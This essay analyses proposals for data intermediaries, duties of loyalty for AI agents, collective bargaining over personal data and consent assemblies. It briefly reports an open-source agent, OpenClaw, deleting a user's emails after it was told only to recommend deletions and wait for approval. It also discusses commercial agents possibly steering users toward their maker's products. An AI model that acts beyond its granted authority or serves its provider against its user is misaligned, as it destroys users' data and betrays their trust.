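In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening these rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Notification would become voluntary, and an intermediary could run other services within the same company if it kept the functions separate. These changes would make intermediaries cheaper to set up, which may be sensible if the present rules have deterred them, but would also weaken a protection against the conflicts of interest that worry King.

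### Whether today's AI agents are independent enough

Consumer AI agents can already do much of what the task force imagined for Valexander. They can remember preferences, deal with several services and agree to terms without asking their user each time. But many of those available in 2026 would have difficulty meeting the task force's condition of financial independence, because their makers sell advertising, goods or both.

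Amazon is the main example in *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026). Its "Buy for Me" feature, launched in April 2025, can buy goods from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 the company made this part of Alexa for Shopping, which also draws on a person's shopping history and audio data. Amazon benefits if people stay in its app, and it can learn from what they buy elsewhere. It does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. *Designing Loyalty* shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers but does not measure whether Amazon does so.

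An agent that isn't backed by a large platform can avoid some of these conflicts and still serve its user badly. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for approval. In fiduciary terms, that is closer to a failure of care than of loyalty, and people who delegate their data rights need both from an agent.

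Agents also often log in with their user's own credentials, so the company they are dealing with sees only the user. It cannot tell what the user authorised the agent to do, and a court may struggle to establish who was responsible. Genasci Smith, Wu and King want agents to carry credentials that identify the user, the company controlling the agent and the limits of its authority. A data intermediary would need similar credentials to prove that it is authorised to act for its members.

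They also propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and they could not steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harm those users. They could use data from a task only for that task, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. Agents would need the user's approval for high-stakes actions.

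This is in tension with King's earlier position. In 2024, King and Meinhardt argued against relying on such duties for platforms because platforms have conflicts of interest. The 2026 proposal would put such a duty on platforms whenever they run agents. This duty is narrower, since it covers only the task a user has delegated, and the proposal notes that doctors and financial firms already manage conflicting obligations. But the case for a separate intermediary is weaker if the law can make Amazon's agent loyal enough, and if it can't, King's 2024 objection about conflicts of interest applies to the proposal too.

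No federal law currently imposes this duty. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released in June 2026, would create a registry of trusted agent providers and prohibit agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user. Researchers are still working out how to test agents for loyalty. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, which describes a workshop held with two Stanford centres, raises the question of whether agents will serve consumers or become "sophisticated sales funnels". Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative has since commissioned the evaluation framework in Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026). For now, consumers have little basis for assuming that a commercial agent is independent.

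### What King has recommended since

King's recent policy work puts more weight on rules for companies than on intermediaries. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, her November 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, King (2025) asked Congress to require safer chatbot design, limit personal data in AI training and make developers report measures of harm. She did not mention data intermediaries, but the hearing was about chatbots, so the omission is weak evidence of her view of them. She also observed that general-purpose chatbots have no fiduciary responsibility to put users' well-being above their business model, a point that anticipates the 2026 proposal on agents.

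The April 2026 brief by King and Saade is a better test because it covers the governance of personal data in AI much more broadly. They recommend keeping personal data out of training where possible, including by making chatbot training opt-in. They want developers to disclose all their training data sources, and they criticise California's disclosure law, AB 2013, because it has produced short, vague reports and has no specific enforcement provisions. They also ask developers to build privacy into their systems and to block some personal information from appearing in a model's answers. They treat this blocking as a backstop, partly because a developer may have to keep the information it wants to suppress.

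Almost all of these duties fall on developers, which fits the scope claim. King and Saade make room for individual choice mainly by praising DROP. They argue that without "automated, scalable methods" to exercise their preferences, people will keep bearing the burden of one-off requests. The same complaint led King to intermediaries in 2024, but the remedy here is a state-run tool that sends a fixed instruction. The brief does not recommend data intermediaries or any other body that would negotiate for people collectively. This omission suggests that King now sees automated refusal and direct regulation as the more immediate priorities, though it doesn't establish that she has changed her mind about intermediaries.

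## Objections to data intermediaries and the replies to them

King and Meinhardt's white paper had a friendly but fairly limited reception. The Living Library, an online digest, reposted their summary without comment. *Are we hallucinating about privacy and AI*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reviews the paper at length but gives intermediaries only one paragraph. It agrees that a system of individual harms and rights may not fully address the risks AI poses to society. The firm's main reservation is that the effect on AI innovation is unclear. King and Meinhardt had already accepted that their proposals might slow some AI progress, which they said "may be a feature, not a bug".

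Direct criticism of King's intermediaries appears scarce. Most of the objections below concern data intermediaries in general, and several are older than the white paper. Solove and Hartzog (2024) come closest to a direct challenge, because King and Meinhardt rely on earlier work by each of them. The two law professors conclude that the law "can't empower individuals when it is the system that renders them powerless". They think the law's main goal should be to control how data is collected, used and disclosed, rather than to give individuals control. King could reply that an intermediary with legal powers would change the system too, but whether that reply works depends on what powers the intermediary gets.

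### Trust

Biometric Update's *WEF pushes data intermediaries for privacy protection*, a 2022 review of the World Economic Forum task force's report, criticizes the task force for taking trustworthiness for granted. It is unclear how a firm would prove that it deserved trust, since companies and governments have tried for years and failed. An intermediary might quietly serve data buyers, as some estate agents appear to represent the seller while taking fees from the buyer. It could also be as easy to hack as any other organization.

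Fiduciary duties forbid the estate agent's trick, but members would first have to notice it. Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed answer in *Toward Associational Data Rights*, a policy brief for the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank. They propose Data Rights Associations, non-profit intermediaries that would need a regulator's certificate to operate. Members would own and govern each association and could sue it for disloyalty. No company could form or control an association that bargains with it. The regulator could order audits and revoke an association's licence.

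One of their suggested tests is that associations might have to show that members are satisfied and make few complaints. This test is weak because people who never learn that a better deal was available would not know to complain.

An intermediary that pools rights but not data holds less for hackers to steal. It still has to check what companies do with the data, and Cochrane and colleagues suggest cryptographic attestation, in which a company's servers produce mathematical proof of the software they are running. Apple already does this for the servers that handle some iPhone AI requests. An association could use such proofs and privacy-preserving audits to confirm, without seeing members' conversations, that a company had kept them out of a training set. However, the proofs cover only the systems that the company submits for attestation.

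The law professor Julie Cohen doubts that duties of loyalty achieve much for services with millions of users. In the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021), she compares them to saying that she trusts her desk chair not to collapse. After an accident, it is more useful to discuss material tolerances and manufacturing specifications. Her argument is about platforms, but it also applies to an intermediary that deals with millions of members through a standard interface. Regulators would need specific rules as well as general duties. One such rule is the EU's requirement that intermediaries provide their service through a separate legal entity.

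King and Meinhardt also warn that without clearly defined duties of care, policymakers could "inadvertently create a new class of data brokers". In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) show how profitable such a business could be, using an economic model in which an intermediary buys data from consumers and resells it to firms. Because one consumer's data helps predict what others will do, people gain little by refusing to sell once others have sold, and the intermediary can pay them less. The intermediary profits most by hiding consumers' identities while giving firms precise information about demand. As the number of consumers grows, it captures the total value of the information.

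The model's intermediary is a profit-seeking reseller, which King's is not supposed to be. But the model shows that an intermediary could keep every identity secret and still take the gains for itself. Besides confidentiality and good security, members therefore need the "thick" duty of loyalty, which requires the intermediary to seek good terms for them.

### Money

An intermediary's loyalty depends partly on who pays it. Cochrane and colleagues leave the choice of funding open, provided the money doesn't compromise an association's independence. The association could charge its members, accept donations or keep a percentage of what companies pay the members. It could also charge the companies, perhaps at rates set by law to prevent kickbacks.

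Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company earns $20 a year from each user's data. An association with 25,000 members persuades the company to pay them a tenth of that. The members receive $50,000 in total, and a 10% commission gives the association $5,000, which would not pay for one negotiator. If the association needs $500,000 a year for lawyers, engineers and audits, it must charge each member $20, as much as the company earns from their data. With 10 million members, the same budget would cost each member five cents.

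These figures are invented, but they suggest that an intermediary would have to be large, subsidised or supported by people who care a lot about privacy. An intermediary paid by commission would also earn nothing when members only want a company to stop collecting their data. Cochrane and colleagues suggest that associations with public aims, such as children's safety, could operate as charities. A compulsory levy on companies, like the fees that fund California's deletion platform, would provide a steadier income that doesn't depend on reaching a deal.

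### Leverage

Companies have little reason to negotiate with an intermediary until it has many members, but people have little reason to join until it can negotiate. King's suggestion that companies divest themselves of personal data would solve this problem, but it would require a drastic change in the law. Cochrane and colleagues would solve it with a legal duty to bargain, modelled on US labour law.

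An association would first have to show a regulator that it represented enough people, either 25,000 members who use a company's product or members whose data bring the company an estimated $1 million a year. The company would then have to meet the association, supply relevant information and bargain in good faith. If talks failed, each side would submit a final offer and a neutral panel would choose between them. This discourages extreme demands, since the panel is likely to pick the more reasonable offer. The company could not give members a worse service or reward users for staying out of the association.

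Under these rules, an association's power would come more from the law than from the data it could withhold. In the example of the company with 50 million users, an association's 25,000 members are 0.05% of users and bring in $500,000 of the company's $1 billion, so losing them all would hardly affect it. The company could face as many as 2,000 associations of that size, so the proposal lets a regulator combine them into a manageable number of bargaining groups.

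Cochrane and colleagues criticise top-down privacy rules for imposing one answer on communities with different values, but arbitration brings back the same problem. A panel choosing between two offers needs some idea of what fair terms are, and companies and associations would soon learn to bargain with that idea in mind. Public officials, or the arbitrators they delegate to, would still make many of the hard decisions.

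Antitrust law may be another obstacle, because it generally forbids competing sellers to agree on prices. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 gave US farmers an exemption so that they could bargain with buyers through cooperatives. A 2023 bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have let publishers negotiate jointly with large technology companies. Courts might not treat people who license their own data as competing sellers, but an intermediary that set a common price for millions of them would risk an antitrust challenge.

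Cochrane and colleagues would let associations work together as long as the combination is not monopolistic or anticompetitive. That condition leaves unclear whether a joint refusal to supply data would be allowed. Such a refusal is an intermediary's main threat, and it is the conduct a company would be most likely to call anticompetitive. An explicit antitrust exemption, like the one for farmers, would be safer.

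### Representation

An intermediary could be honest, solvent and powerful and still harm people who never joined it. Viljoen (2021) explains in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, and can apply what they learn to anyone with the same characteristics. All of those people therefore have an interest in whether the company collects the data, but the law gives the decision to the person who supplies it.

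Viljoen criticizes two popular reforms for relying on individual claims. One would let people sell their data as property, and the other would protect data as an extension of the self. Individual control can also block uses that would benefit other people, so she wants democratic institutions to weigh the competing interests, not simply reduce collection.

The economist Kasy, in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, gives a hypothetical example about job applicants. Employers would like to screen out people who will later have to care for children or relatives. Applicants know this and keep quiet about their plans. Now suppose that an intermediary's 10,000 members agree to share theirs, and that the company receiving the data compares them with public property records. The numbers here are made up for illustration:

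| Members | Number | Expect to become carers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a larger home in the past year | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Did not | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,400 | 24% |

Anna is not a member and has told nobody her plans, but she has just moved to a larger home. An employer that buys the company's predictions will put her chance of becoming a carer at 80%. In Kasy's notation, *Y* is the sensitive fact, *X* is the public feature and *β* describes how they are related. The company's prediction is *Ŷ* = 0.10 + 0.70*X*, where *X* is 1 for people who have moved and 0 for everyone else. The company needs Anna's *X*, which is public, and estimates the 0.10 and 0.70 from other people's data.

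If one member who had moved and expected to become a carer withdrew, the estimate for Anna would fall from 80% to 79.99%. If nine in ten members withdrew at random, the company would still have data on about 200 movers, and its estimate would probably stay within six percentage points of 80%.

This also weakens the intermediary's leverage. In the earlier bargaining example, a company that lost a fifth of its data also lost a fifth of its revenue. The loss might be proportional for advertising aimed at the people who left, but the company could still learn most patterns from the four-fifths who stayed.

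Technical protections don't necessarily help. King and Meinhardt mention differential privacy as a way to share data safely. It adds random noise so that the results barely depend on any one person's data. Kasy objects that this protects the person who shares but still lets the company learn *β*. He adds that it removes people's reason to withhold their data, which can leave them worse off as a group. He compares this to subsidising carbon emissions to compensate individuals for climate change.

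A speaker in American Compass' *All Knowing Algorithms Author Discussion* suggests that an intermediary could transform or pool people's data and remove some of it before sharing. This would work for an address book that lists other people's phone numbers, but it would not help Anna, because the members' records contain no information about her.

King and Meinhardt know about this problem and cite Viljoen's work. When they describe the intermediary as "focusing on the individual first as the atomic unit", they are contrasting individuals with the incompatible systems of different platforms, not rejecting collective interests. But their intermediary would still follow its members' preferences, and every member in the example may be happy with the deal that harms Anna.

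Their other two suggestions fill only part of this gap. Opt-in collection would reduce the amount of data, but even if 70% of people refuse, data from the other 30% is usually more than enough to reveal a pattern. Documentation of training data would show that the members had consented, so the prediction tool would pass. King and Meinhardt concede that it is not yet clear when such documents would identify systems that nobody should build. A law against using predicted family responsibilities in hiring would protect Anna more directly and would not need an intermediary.

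Cohen reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. She argues that people who choose among preset options cannot change the technical and commercial arrangements through which their data travels, or stop companies from inferring what they declined to reveal. She doubts that data cooperatives would fix this, because shared governance works best in small, fairly uniform communities that manage a resource with clear boundaries, and personal data has none of these features. Differences in power also matter, as when open-source software licensing spread easily among hobbyists and researchers but ran into trouble once it conflicted with the interests of large companies.

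She also expects collective consent schemes to copy the bodies that license music, which handle huge numbers of small transactions by standardising the terms. Cochrane and colleagues cite the same bodies as a success, because most performers could not defend their rights alone. Both can be right, since a standard licence may work well for getting people paid but poorly for letting them forbid a particular use. Cohen's objection is harder to avoid because an intermediary needs many members to cover its costs, and growth makes it less like the small communities in which shared governance works.

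Cohen wrote in 2021 that no user-governed cooperative of this kind existed. There are small examples of data pooling, such as Driver's Seat, a cooperative of on-demand drivers that combined its members' driving data, sold it to city agencies and shared the profits. But selling data to a city is much easier than making Uber change its terms.

Viljoen herself evidently thinks collective bargaining is worth trying, since she co-wrote the Institute for Family Studies proposal with three others, though the four do not all endorse every argument in it. The proposal does more than King's to protect outsiders. If an association won a ban on selling data to brokers, for instance, the company would have to apply the ban to all similar users by default. An association could also sue another whose agreement unreasonably harmed its members' rights. Anna might benefit from either rule. But the company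 and the association would decide together which terms applied to everyone, and she would have no say unless she joined an association.

### Reach

An intermediary can grant or refuse a licence only if a company needs to ask for one. Developers that scrape public web pages don't ask, and they have already trained models on those pages. King and Meinhardt admit that it is "hard to compete with free and unregulated data". They therefore want public and private investment in ethically sourced datasets, so that licensed data becomes cheaper, safer and better than scraped data. The price of licensed data would have to fall a great deal for that to happen, because scraped data costs almost nothing to copy.

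Cochrane and colleagues would change the law instead. An association could forbid companies from using its members' data or content in AI models without permission, including material scraped from public websites. Companies would publish quarterly reports on what they collected and how they used it, so associations could discover breaches. Because nobody can reliably remove data from a trained model, an association could realistically ask only for payment or for the data to be left out of the next model.

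The objection is weaker for chatbots. Developers collect conversations directly from their users, and new conversations keep arriving, so an intermediary would have something to withhold.

### Abuse of collective rights

In *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse* (2023), Lubin worries that once the law recognises groups' data rights, people with power can define who belongs to a group to exclude the minorities those rights were meant to help. Governments can also claim to speak for the group. Lubin's main example is China, which has used arguments about sovereignty and non-interference to defend its treatment of the Uyghurs while collecting their facial images, iris scans and DNA.

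Lubin writes about international human rights law, and a consumer intermediary that people can leave is very different from a state. King's proposal also keeps individual rights and lets an intermediary exercise them on people's behalf, which fits Lubin's recommendation that collective rights should supplement individual ones, not replace them.

The warning applies better to the proposal by Cochrane and colleagues. They treat families and communities as the basic units of digital governance, so a household or a church could itself join an association. One of their examples is a religious association that negotiates for AI tools reflecting particular moral virtues. Other people could end up choosing the terms for a teenager who disagrees with her parents or a dissenter in the congregation. Individuals could leave an association, but a company could require its users to belong to one, as long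 as it didn't choose which. Lubin's approach would give each person a minimum set of rights that no association could bargain away.

### Consent by a randomly chosen panel

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to make collective decisions about data, the consent assembly. Its members would be randomly selected people who broadly match the affected population. They would hear from companies and other interested parties, discuss the proposed use, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. Ireland has used similar assemblies to consider same-sex marriage and abortion. Kasy also favours such assemblies and would pay the participants, give them access to experts and make their decisions binding.

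An assembly does not have to recruit members, and people like Anna have the same chance of selection as anyone else. It could also consider data that companies have already collected, including data they want to reuse for AI training. Random selection may avoid the problem Facebook had when it let users vote on its data policies. The votes began in 2009 and ended in 2012 after few people took part. Cochrane and colleagues add that Facebook's users could only vote on options the company presented, so an assembly would need the power to write its own conditions.

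The evidence for consent assemblies is still thin. Kyi and colleagues developed the idea through speculative design, a method for imagining possible futures, and did not run an assembly. They cite an experiment in which participants negotiating privacy preferences reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, taking a little over three minutes on average. That result is encouraging, but agreeing on settings with a few other people is much easier than deciding how a company may train an AI model on the data of millions.

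The consent rules that limit trusted digital agents would also be an obstacle for panels, because a panel's approval would bind people who had never agreed. Legislators would probably have to create a new legal basis for processing data.

Random selection also does not stop a majority from voting against a minority. If 24% of applicants expect to become carers, an assembly of 50 would include about 12 of them. The other 38 might decide they would do better in the job market if employers could identify the carers. Anna would be fairly represented and would still lose, unless the law already barred the assembly from approving that use of data.
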